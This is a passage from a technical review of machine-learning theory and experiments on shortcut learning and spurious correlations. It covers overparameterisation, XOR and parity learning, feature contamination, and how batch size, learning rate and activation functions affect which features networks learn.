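- a noise variance of at least 1 for the core feature, and at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)) for the shortcut, where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- a total variance of at most n_maj/600² for the pure-noise coordinates.

For large enough N, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. With no noise coordinates, and in a limiting case where the shortcut is noiseless, the reweighted classifier's worst-group error is below one quarter. The theorem's conditions require at least about 200,000 examples, and the minority share in Waterbirds is about 100 times the maximum they allow. The theorem proves the mechanism is possible, and the experiments show it can operate under much less extreme conditions.

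### When does a larger model help the minority?

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, once a network has more hidden units than training examples, making it larger reduces error on the minority group or leaves it unchanged. The two groups have the same distribution of inputs but follow different linear rules, β₁ for the majority and β₀ for the minority. The network has a random, fixed hidden layer and is trained to minimise ordinary squared error. If several solutions fit the training data, training selects the one with the shortest weight vector. The result is derived in the limit where the numbers of examples, input features and hidden units grow together.

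Predictions for the minority can still be very poor after an improvement of this kind. Suppose the two rules are exact opposites and 80% of the examples follow β₁. With unlimited data, the best single linear predictor has coefficients 0.6β₁. Its squared error on the minority is 2.56 times that of a model that always predicts zero.

Two more of their results limit the conclusion further. In linear regression without the random hidden layer, more overparameterisation increased the minority error when the labels had little noise. In classification, larger models helped the minority if the angle between β₀ and β₁ was acute and harmed it if the angle was obtuse.

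The result about angles suggests a link with the shortcut experiments. We can describe the majority by weights (c, s) on the core feature and the shortcut, and the minority by (c, −s). The angle between them is acute if c is larger than s and obtuse if s is larger. Similarly, larger models in the synthetic experiments did harm only when the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature. This is only an analogy, because the two groups in a shortcut problem have different inputs.

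*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* seems to point in yet another direction. Bombari and Mondelli prove that linear regression without a penalty has no dependence on a redundant shortcut, on average over the label noise, if the data determine a unique solution. They measure dependence by the covariance from the earlier example of the boat and the truck. A ridge penalty creates dependence. For large datasets, the covariance is close to

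θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where θ contains the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P keeps only the shortcut coordinates. The effective penalty τ solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ].

They also prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where strengthening the penalty makes the model depend more on the shortcut. Tuning the penalty for average performance therefore selects a model that uses the shortcut.

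The equation for τ explains why too few examples can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the input consists of independent pairs of coordinates, one core and one shortcut, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If there are more weights than examples, τ stays positive even as λ approaches zero. Solving the equation in that limit gives the weights below, as multiples of the true core weight.

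| Weights per training example | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut ÷ core | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The covariance eventually falls because all the weights become small, but the shortcut's relative importance keeps rising. In this example, overparameterisation means more input coordinates per training example. Bombari and Mondelli show that a wider network with random features is equivalent to linear regression with an effective penalty that depends on the network's size.

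Most of the disagreement about model size thus comes from different assumptions.

| Source | Training | Difference between the groups | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* | Classification, with groups reweighted | The shortcut agrees or disagrees with the label | Harms the minority if it is small and the shortcut is informative |
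| Maity and colleagues | Regression with random features, unweighted | Different rules, same inputs | Helps the minority or makes no difference |
| Maity and colleagues | Classification with random features | Different rules, same inputs | Depends on the angle between the rules |
| *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* | Regression with a ridge penalty | No separate groups | Changes the effective penalty, and with it the dependence |

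Reweighting matters most in this comparison because it gives small models a low worst-group error, an advantage that disappears once a model can fit all the training data. Without reweighting, the CelebA and Waterbirds models had a high worst-group error at every size, so larger models had much less room to do worse. The finding that size does no harm under ordinary training therefore does not contradict the finding that it cancels the benefit of reweighting.

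Both lines of work support discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Unlike reweighting, this reduces the number of examples that a classifier based on the core feature would have to memorise. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with reweighting on all of it. Maity and colleagues find that discarding examples helps most when the two rules are far apart. When the rules are similar and the model is very large, discarding examples works slightly worse than training on everything, because the discarded examples would also have helped the model learn about the minority.

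## What has been proved for networks that learn their own features?

Most of the results so far concern models whose features stay fixed during training, or data that a linear boundary can separate. In both cases the core feature is available from the start. But a network that recognizes birds in images has to learn to detect them from pixels, and an easier feature may interfere with that learning. To study this interference, theorists use core features that no linear rule can represent.

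### XOR and parity

Suppose every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. The parity of a set of coordinates is their product, and its degree is the number of coordinates in the set. A parity of degree two is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, which depends only on whether the two coordinates are equal.

Let y = −x₁x₂, so the label is +1 when the first two coordinates differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither coordinate alone is correlated with the label, and no linear rule gets more than three of the four right. A small network can compute the label exactly:

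y = (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)/2.

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four units are enough, but training first has to turn their weights towards x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Parities of higher degree are even harder to learn, because the label is uncorrelated with every product of fewer coordinates, so finding only some of the relevant coordinates does not improve the network's predictions.

### How a simpler shortcut delays a parity

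Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset in which both features are parities on separate sets of coordinates. The core parity has degree c and always equals the label. The shortcut parity has degree s and equals the label on a fraction 1 − ρ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are random. They call one feature simpler than another if gradient-based training learns it faster, which for parities means a lower degree.

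The shortcut's advantage is visible before training starts. For some of the hidden units, the initial gradient on the shortcut's coordinates exceeds the gradient on the core coordinates by a factor of order

(1 − 2ρ)·n^((c−s)/2),

where n is the total number of coordinates and both gradients are relative to those on the irrelevant coordinates. With n = 100, ρ = 0.05, a shortcut of degree 2 and a core parity of degree 4, the factor is of order 90. If the degrees are equal, the shortcut's gradient is the smaller one, by the factor 1 − 2ρ.

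Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a steady supply of new examples. They measured how long its outputs took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on group-balanced data. Easy shortcuts delayed this considerably, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. But even at ρ = 0.01, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

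They explain the delay with the loss-weight calculation given earlier, in which learning the shortcut reduces the gradient for the core feature to 4ρ(1 − ρ) times its initial value. The calculation assumes that the network has already split into a part that computes the shortcut and a remainder whose output is close to zero.

The experiments support that assumption. With a shortcut of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and ρ = 0.1, some units developed large weights on the shortcut's coordinates and kept them, while others slowly developed weights on the core coordinates. Qiu and colleagues partly explain why units of the first kind rarely switch. Under certain conditions, a unit's shortcut weights are so large that the core coordinates no longer affect whether the unit is active. The examples' effects on its core weights then cancel out. In a small network, such units might use up the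 capacity that the core feature needs.

Separate units also help explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce dependence on the shortcut. When Qiu and colleagues retrained it on group-balanced data, the output weights of the shortcut's units fell sharply relative to those of the core units. With staircase functions, which add up products of increasing degree (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on), the network learned both features at the same time, even though it stored them in separate units. This matters for methods that look for minority examples among an early model's errors.

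#### Why the shortcut remains after the core feature is learned

At ρ = 0.1, the shortcut stayed in the hidden layer long after the network had learned the core parity, and regularisation did not remove it. At ρ = 0.4, it gradually faded. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues model the output as γ_c·(core) + γ_s·(shortcut) and ask which γ_s minimises the logistic loss for a given γ_c. They write that the best γ_s tends to zero as γ_c grows without limit, so a positive value remains only because training is finite.

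Their formula for the loss gives a different limit. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best γ_s tends to ½ log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the same limit as in the example of statistical skew. The shortcut would therefore remain however long training lasted, which makes its persistence easier to explain than they suggest.

### A theorem about the whole training run

Qiu and colleagues analysed separate stages of training and assumed the starting conditions for each. LaBonte and Muthukumar removed those assumptions in the simplest case, where the shortcut has degree one and the core feature has degree two. Their inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the shortcut x₃ matches the label with probability 1 − ρ, and the other d − 3 coordinates are random.

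The network has p ReLU units, and its output is

f(x) = (1/p) Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x).

At the start, each weight vector w_j has length θ and a random direction, and each output weight a_j is +θ or −θ. SGD trains both layers on logistic loss, with a new batch of m examples at every step. The network never sees an example twice, so it cannot memorise the minority, and any failure must come from the way it learns features.

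The theorem needs the following conditions, where C is a large constant and "far below" means that the ratio tends to zero as d grows:

- The learning rate η is far above log(d)/d^C and far below 1/(log d)³.
- The width p is far above (log d)⁵ and far below d^C.
- The initial scale θ is far above d^(−C/2) and far below 1/(log d)^(5C).
- The batch size m is far above d(log d)⁶/θ².
- The minority share ρ is far below 1/log d.

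Then, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority. In high dimensions, it gets nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong. This holds after about log(d)/η steps if θ is a power of 1/d, or about log(d)/(η log log d) steps if θ is a power of 1/log d.

These training lengths come from an earlier theorem by Margalit Glasgow. She proved that the same kind of network, trained on the same data without a shortcut, learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps from d examples, up to powers of log d. The comparison is close but not exact, because when the number of steps matches hers, the new theorem requires a much smaller initial scale. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that difference alone to slow the learning of XOR.

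### The three phases

The proof tracks two quantities for each unit. The shortcut weight is the unit's weight on x₃. The XOR weight is the length of the unit's weight vector along the useful direction, which is x₁ − x₂ for units with a positive output weight and x₁ + x₂ for units with a negative one.

| Phase | Approximate number of steps | Shortcut weight | XOR weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log(d)/d)/η | Takes the sign of the output weight | Stays near its initial value |
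| Ib | log log(d)/η | Grows exponentially | Grows, but from far behind |
| II | (log(d)/log log(d) + log(1/θ))/η | Keeps growing, more and more slowly | Barely grows |

#### Phase Ia: the signs align

A unit with a positive output weight raises the network's output whenever it is active. This lowers the loss on average if the unit is active mainly when x₃ = +1, so training pushes its shortcut weight up, and it pushes the shortcut weight down for units with a negative output weight. About half the shortcut weights start with the wrong sign, but each is a single coordinate of a random vector of length θ, so its size is typically only θ/√d. Each step moves it by about ηθ, so about 1/(η√d) steps correct most units. The factor √(log d) allows for the units whose wrong-signed weights start out largest.

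#### Phase Ib: the shortcut grows exponentially

The network's outputs are still close to zero, so every example has almost the same weight in the gradient. The push on the shortcut weight is proportional to the unit's output weight and to ½ − ρ. As the shortcut weight grows, so does the output weight, which in turn increases the push. Up to constants, each step adds

η(|shortcut weight| + θ)

to the size of the shortcut weight. For the XOR weight, the increase is at most of order

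η(XOR weight) + ηθ(log d)^C/√d.

Both weights can grow exponentially at similar rates, but the second term is smaller for XOR by a factor of √d, ignoring powers of log d. With d = 10,000, that is a factor of 100. The shortcut gets this head start because x₃ alone is correlated with the label, whereas neither x₁ nor x₂ is. x₁ and x₂ provide a useful gradient only on inputs where they determine whether the unit is active, and such inputs are few for a random unit.

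Nothing suppresses the XOR weight yet, but by the end of this phase the sign of the output matches the shortcut x₃ on almost every input. The outputs are still small, so the network depends on the shortcut before it has made a confident prediction. This part of the proof works for any constant ρ below one half.

#### Phase II: the shortcut suppresses XOR

Now the margins become large enough to change the examples' weights. They concentrate around a positive value on the majority and a negative value on the minority, both roughly equal in size to the average squared shortcut weight. If g is that size and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), each step changes the shortcut weight by about

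η(shortcut weight)(1 − ρ − σ(g)).

Growth is exponential while g is small and slows as σ(g) approaches 1 − ρ.

The gradient on the XOR weight shrinks for two reasons. The first is the gradient starvation described earlier, in which majority examples are weighted by about e^(−g) in the gradient. The second arises only when the network learns its features. Once the shortcut weight dominates a unit, x₃ almost always determines whether the unit is active, and inputs on which x₁ and x₂ make a difference become exponentially rare. Qiu and colleagues make a similar argument. Throughout this phase, the XOR weight grows by no more than a power of log d.

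### Why the minority share has to vanish

Only Phase II uses the condition on ρ. The proof covers training until g reaches about log log d, and it requires the shortcut weight to keep growing throughout. By the last formula, growth stops when σ(g) = 1 − ρ, or g = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). This value exceeds log log d only if ρ < 1/(1 + log d). The theorem assumes the stronger condition that ρ becomes negligible compared with 1/log d as the dimension d grows.

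No fixed minority share meets that condition, so the theorem does not cover a sequence of problems in which 5% of the examples always contradict the shortcut. The theorem also describes the network only after about log(d)/η steps, when minority accuracy is close to zero. It does not establish what happens if training continues.

LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a constant ρ, using 100 coordinates, 10 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. For large enough ρ, several units learned XOR at around step 500. In similar runs with 50 units, the average minority margin eventually became positive and the network classified both groups perfectly. As in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the units with large XOR weights had small shortcut weights and vice versa, and the shortcut never disappeared completely.

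### An idealised calculation for a constant minority share

To explain the simulations, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduce Phase II to a single representative unit with a shortcut weight u and an XOR weight v. They set the size of its output weight equal to u, so the margin is u(v + u) on the majority and u(v − u) on the minority. The minority margin becomes positive when v overtakes u. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the equations are

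du/dt = u[(1 − ρ)σ(−u(v + u)) − ρσ(−u(v − u))],

dv/dt = u²v[(1 − ρ)σ(−u(v + u)) + ρσ(−u(v − u))].

Their Lemma 5.1 has two parts. If v = 0, u moves steadily towards √(log((1 − ρ)/ρ)) and stays there, because the pushes from the two groups then cancel. If u starts at that value and v starts close to zero, then v grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ρ(1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/ρ),

as long as v is too small to affect the margins. The time until v overtakes u is the logarithm of their initial ratio, divided by R. For an initial XOR weight of 0.01, this gives:

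| Minority share ρ | Shortcut weight at balance | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.280 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.444 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.195 | 21 |

Reducing the minority share from 5% to 0.1% makes the wait about 22 times as long, increasing it from 18 units of time to 404. At a learning rate of 0.05, this is an increase from about 370 steps to about 8,100, though the simplified model drops too many constants for these step counts to be real predictions.

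The lemma also suggests how the theorem and the simulations can be consistent. At the end of Phase I the XOR weight is about θ/√d, up to powers of log d, so the crossing time for a fixed ρ is at least of order log d. The training time in the theorem is of the same order. With a fixed minority share, the network may therefore need only a constant multiple of that time to reach the crossing, but with a vanishing share the crossing comes later than any such multiple.

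The last row of the table shows where the idealisation fails. At ρ = 0.4 the crossing takes longer than at ρ = 0.2, and at ρ = 0.5, where x₃ carries no information, R is zero and the XOR weight would never grow. Real networks do learn XOR in that case. The error comes from setting the output weight equal to the shortcut weight, which prevents the XOR weight from growing without a shortcut. The lemma therefore cannot be used to calculate how much longer XOR takes to learn with a shortcut than without one.

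### What a full proof would still need

The equation for v comes from an upper bound. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the XOR weight grows no faster than a certain rate in Phase II, and in the idealised model it grows at about that rate. An upper bound is what they need to prove suppression, but to prove that the network eventually learns XOR they would need a lower bound, which they do not have for constant ρ.

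The lemma is also limited because it follows a single unit, which first carries the shortcut and then XOR, whereas in the simulations different units carry them. A proof would have to show how some units escape the shortcut while others keep it. Qiu and colleagues likewise describe proving that the two groups stay separate as particularly difficult.

LaBonte and Muthukumar first suggest that the shortcut weight u eventually falls because it overshoots its balance point, and this fall would weaken the suppression of XOR. But in their one-unit equations, with very small steps, u cannot overshoot while v is zero. It falls only after v has grown enough to change the margins. Which of these happens in a wide network is an open question.

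The Phase II proof relies on margins that cluster around two values of opposite sign, but they do not cluster this way in the simulations with larger ρ. LaBonte and Muthukumar propose instead tracking the distribution of all the units' weights over time in an infinitely wide network. They expect this to need new versions of their gradient bounds. A complete proof of that kind would still apply only to two-layer networks trained on inputs of ±1 with one core feature and one shortcut.

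### Which directions small weights grow towards

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, start from the other end, with general data but no explicit shortcut. They study a two-layer network with a slightly smoothed ReLU, trained by gradient flow on logistic loss from very small weights. While the outputs are close to zero, the units hardly affect one another, and each one follows the slope of the same function of its weight vector v:

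G(v) = (1/2n) Σ y_i ReLU(v·x_i),

where n is the number of training examples. A unit pointing in a fixed direction of length 1 grows exponentially at the rate |G| in that direction. If the initial weights are small enough, even a slight difference in rates has time to become decisive. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the units which matter end up close to the directions where |G| is largest, and that the others stay negligible. The set of these directions depends on the data and not on the number of units, so a wider network gains no further features at this stage.

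We can apply this to the XOR data with a shortcut, leaving out the random coordinates. In the direction of the shortcut alone, |G| is (1 − 2ρ)/4. In the best direction that makes real use of XOR, it is ½√((¼ − ρ)² + ⅛), for ρ up to ¼. With ρ = 0.05, the values are 0.225 and 0.203, so the units that matter all turn towards the shortcut. The two values are equal at ρ = 1/8, and above that the best direction lies mainly along XOR.

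Phase I of LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof favours the shortcut for every constant ρ below one half, whereas the other result has a threshold at 1/8. They differ because they take different limits. When the dimension grows, the shortcut's initial advantage dominates the short first phase. When the dimension stays fixed and the initial weights shrink, the units have time to turn towards whichever direction has the highest growth rate.

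Tsoy and Konstantinov study the end of training on XOR-like data without a shortcut. They assume that a network of four units converges to the four useful directions, which they confirm in simulations but do not prove. Under this assumption, they show that a large network started from small enough weights converges to the same four directions and loses everything else its random units could initially represent.

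They tested the practical consequence on image pairs, each a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit matched the photograph's class perfectly in training, so there was no minority. They trained a ResNet-18 and then fitted a new linear classifier to its last-layer features, using pairs in which the digit was random. It classified the photographs with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. With light regularisation, accuracy fell by 8 points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger coefficients, apparently because the features still contained the information about the photographs at a smaller scale.

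### A convolutional network in which small advantages explode

The proof in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues) allows the minority share to be constant. Each input consists of three patches in any order: the core vector multiplied by the label and by a strength β_c, the shortcut vector multiplied by *a* and by a strength β_s, and noise. The network applies every filter to every patch, cubes the results and adds them up.

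Here the core feature is a single direction, so it is easier to learn than XOR. The difficulty comes from the cube, which makes a filter's inner product with a feature, q, grow at each step in proportion to q². This is faster than exponential growth. In continuous time, q = q₀/(1 − Aq₀t), where q₀ is the starting value and A is a constant for that feature, so q becomes infinite at t = 1/(Aq₀). If the shortcut's constant is twice the core feature's and both inner products start at the same value, the core feature's has only doubled when the shortcut's becomes infinite.

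Deng and colleagues find that the shortcut wins if

β_c³ < β_s³(1 − 2ρ).

When the minority fraction ρ is 0.05, the shortcut needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature for the network to learn it first. The theorem assumes a much stronger shortcut and follows gradient descent until the network has learned it. At that point, the filters' inner products with the core vector are still close to their initial size, average accuracy is 1 − ρ, and minority accuracy is zero. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first, even when the groups are very unequal. Experiments on artificial data with ρ = 0.02 confirmed both cases.

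The theorem can keep ρ constant because it covers only the early part of training, when the logistic weights have barely changed. It therefore corresponds to Phase I of LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, not Phase II. Neither theorem shows that a network with a fixed minority share depends on the shortcut permanently.

Deng and colleagues also based a training method on their analysis. When the groups are the same size, the shortcut's gradient is zero from the start, so they first train on a balanced subset and then add the remaining data in small portions. The method requires group labels. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary training, but training on the balanced subset alone gave 86.9%.

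### Learning features that have no correlation with the label

These theorems all explain why a network learns a feature that predicts the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a ReLU network can also learn features that do not predict the label at all. Each input in the proof is a sum of perpendicular feature vectors. The coefficient of each core feature is a positive number multiplied by the label, while the coefficient of each background feature is, in training, a positive number independent of the label.

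This happens because units specialise. Early in training, a large share of the units become active on almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other. If a unit responds to class +1, the examples that activate it push its weights towards their whole input, including the background. Examples of the other class would push the background weights back by the same amount, but they have no effect because the unit is inactive on them. Its background weights therefore grow along with its core weights.

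The background weights do no harm in training, and the loss becomes very small. The theorem's test distribution makes the background coefficients negative. If the core features contribute 1 to a unit's input and the background contributes 0.6, this change of sign lowers the total from 1.6 to 0.4. If the background contributes more than 1, the total becomes negative, so the unit switches off and no longer passes on the core features either. The theorem guarantees a substantial loss on the shifted data. In a linear network, the updates from the two classes cancel, and the background weights stay close to zero.

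This argument depends on the background coefficients being positive. If a unit is active on every example of its class, the push on a background weight is proportional to the average of the corresponding background coefficient, so centring the background features at zero would remove that push.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text that stays relatively accurate under distribution shift. The copies did about as well as CLIP on ordinary test images, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations should have affected the copies and CLIP alike. The units in the copies responded selectively to a few classes, as the theory predicts,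 but other differences in training might also explain the gap.

Feature contamination could also explain the failure on tinted cats and dogs that Nagarajan and colleagues attributed to a hidden correlation between the label and the colour channels. A network with contaminated units might fail in the same way without that correlation, so a drop in accuracy after the background changes does not by itself show that the network learned a shortcut.

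## Do the optimiser, the architecture, the amount of data and pretraining change the preference for shortcuts?

The theorems on feature learning assume a fixed training procedure, but in practice people choose the batch size, learning rate, network and dataset. These choices can matter a great deal. In one experiment described below, changing only the learning rate raised a network's accuracy from 42% to 96%.

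### Batch size

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, mainly trains the part of the network that detects the shortcut, while SGD mainly trains the part that detects the core feature. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies with higher payoffs become more common in a population. Here the players are the training examples. An example's strategy is the direction of its parameter gradient, which mainly trains one part of the network or the other. The example's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update.

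The analysis assumes that both subnetworks already exist and share no neurons. It therefore leaves out how the network builds a detector for the core feature, which is the step that makes XOR hard to learn.

Let T_c and T_s be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have received so far, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure the interference between them. Up to a constant, the payoffs are:

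| Example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | E_c | −γE_c |
| Shortcut | γE_s | E_s |

The errors that remain on core-strategy and shortcut-strategy examples are E_c = 1 + γT_s − T_c and E_s = 1 − T_s − γT_c, respectively. The signs in the table are another important assumption. They mean that training the shortcut subnetwork increases the error on core-strategy examples, but training the core subnetwork reduces the error on shortcut-strategy examples.

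If γ = 0.2, T_c = 0 and T_s = 0.1, then E_c = 1.02 and E_s = 0.90. A full-batch update trains the two subnetworks in proportion to the number of examples using each strategy, and the core strategy then does better only if more than about 57% of the examples already use it. Either strategy persists once all the examples use it. Li and colleagues add a small probability ε that any example switches at random. Leaving the all-shortcut state requires about 57% of the examples to switch at once, while leaving the all-core state requires only about 43%. As ε approaches zero, the population therefore spends almost all its time in the all-shortcut state.

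Their Theorem 11 states this result for T_c + T_s ≤ 1 − β and T_s − T_c ≤ 2γβ/(1 − γ²), where β is between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the second difference as T_c − T_s, but the proof needs T_s − T_c.) The shortcut's lead, T_s − T_c, must therefore stay small. With γ = 0.2 and T_c = 0, the 57% threshold drops below one half once T_s exceeds 0.29, and the same argument then favours the core feature even with full batches.

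With small random batches, Theorem 12 gives the opposite outcome, provided that E_c is larger than E_s and the dataset is large enough. A few core-strategy examples may happen to fill a whole batch. Each then gets 1.02, compared with 0.90 for examples in an all-shortcut batch, so the core strategy spreads. Shortcut-strategy examples gain no such advantage from sharing a batch. The number of switches needed to start the spread depends on the batch size, not the dataset size.

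This could take an extremely long time. If 10% of the examples use the core strategy, a random batch of 128 consists entirely of them with probability about 10⁻¹²⁸. The theorem identifies the state that prevails after unlimited training, and a real training run may end in a different one.

It also doesn't contradict the XOR theorem, in which SGD learns the shortcut and gets nearly every minority example wrong. That theorem uses batches so large that their gradients barely differ from the average gradient, and it covers a limited training time.

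Li and colleagues tested their prediction by training a fully connected network on a two-class Colored MNIST, in which colour matched the class for 90% of the digits. They used either full batches or batches of 128, and training accuracy reached 100% in both cases. The main directions of variation in the examples' gradients separated the colours after full-batch training and the digit classes after small-batch training. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones, but the test images had the same correlation between colour and class as the training images, so these figures hardly measure dependence on colour.

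Their measure of shortcut bias is more useful. It averages two error rates on pairs of images: how often the model makes the same prediction for digits of different classes that share a colour, and how often it makes different predictions for digits of the same class in different colours. A model scores 1 if it uses only colour and 0 if it uses only the digit. Smaller batches lowered this score, while adding random noise to the images raised it.

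To explain the effect of noisy images, they assume that the training of both subnetworks slows over time at a rate τ as memorisation takes over from learning. In simulations that began with the shortcut well ahead, the core subnetwork overtook it at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.8. Because τ is a modelling choice and is not derived from the network, these simulations show only what would follow if noise slowed training in this way.

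### Learning rate

There is stronger evidence that the learning rate matters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey and colleagues trained most of their networks using SGD with a constant learning rate until the networks classified every training example correctly. They tested the networks on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They tried increasingly high learning rates until training diverged or accuracy collapsed, and repeated each experiment at least three times.

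Double MNIST, in the table below, has images of two digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a CIFAR-10 photograph with a digit, which is the shortcut. The minority share was 2.5% in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10% in the listed parity and MNIST-CIFAR experiments.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
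|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but these are the lowest and highest accuracies across the range, not those at its two ends.

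Tuning other settings can help almost as much as tuning the learning rate. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, tuning the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 91.2% for momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and 90.3% for batch size. Combining a large learning rate with weight decay gave 94.3%. The effect of batch size fits the prediction of Li and colleagues, but momentum had almost the same effect, so the size of the steps may matter as much as their randomness.

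Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. It then confidently misclassifies the minority examples, and these mistakes dominate the loss. Suppose a fraction ρ = 0.025 of the examples are in the minority, and the margin is k on every majority example and −k on every minority example. The minority then accounts for 10% of the logistic loss at k = 1, 62% at k = 3 and 98% at k = 6. More generally, their Proposition 1 states that when a shortcut-based network multiplies its outputs by k, the ratio of minority loss to majority loss grows like k·e^(αk), for some positive α.

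The two-number model used earlier to explain gradient starvation suggests why step size would matter. With very small steps, the shortcut stops growing when the gradients from the two groups cancel, at a margin of about 3.7 for ρ = 0.025. A large step can overshoot this point, and the minority examples then push the shortcut back down. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggested that a similar overshoot occurs in their XOR simulations.

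The proposition assumes the large outputs and does not prove that a large learning rate produces them. It also does not prove that the network learns the core feature once the minority dominates the loss. A further proposition shows that, if the core part of the network has already settled, the resulting gradients act mainly on the shortcut part.

Two experimental results fit this account. Across datasets, final accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples during training. Large updates also appeared to reset individual neurons' growing reliance on the shortcut. However, something else about large steps could have produced both results along with the higher accuracy.

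Puli and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that large learning rates keep a model away from the maximum-margin solution and closer to equal margins, and found that the average losses of the majority and minority groups were closer together at large learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite, so equal margins cannot be the general explanation. On Double MNIST, the average majority loss was about 0.0095 times the minority loss at a low learning rate and 0.0000074 times at a high one.

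The benefit may extend to datasets without a planted shortcut. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained at higher learning rates relied less on the background, according to a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output. In CIFAR-10 runs that lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 partway through training, almost all of the gain in accuracy was in place after 1,000 steps.

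### Activation functions and architecture

An optimiser can only select from functions that the network represents easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed which functions those are by replacing ReLU with activation functions learned for a particular task. They defined each activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network from random weights with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the activation function to reduce the network's loss on a separate validation set, and the process repeats with new random weights.

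Teney and colleagues tested shortcut learning on images that combine an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both predicted the label perfectly in training, so no minority of examples contradicted either cue. A fully connected ReLU network relied only on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when the digit was random. Teney and colleagues then learned two activation functions, one using a validation set in which only the digit predicted the label and the other using one in which only the photograph did. Each function shifted the network's preference towards the cue that was predictive in its validation set, although the training images and training algorithm were the same.

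SGD therefore does not inevitably produce a preference for the digit. Teney and colleagues attribute the preference to how well a feature suits the architecture, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. But the method does not solve the problem of identifying the core feature, because someone had to know which tile it was to build the validation set.

The learned function also did not entirely remove the preference for the digit. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the gain depended on stopping early. The training data had no minority of examples in which the digit was misleading, so nothing in it penalised a return to the shortcut.

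On ordinary image classification, learned activation functions gave little or no improvement over ReLU, and those that started from ReLU became smooth versions of it. An activation function that discourages simple solutions could therefore help a model avoid a known shortcut but be of no use on other tasks.

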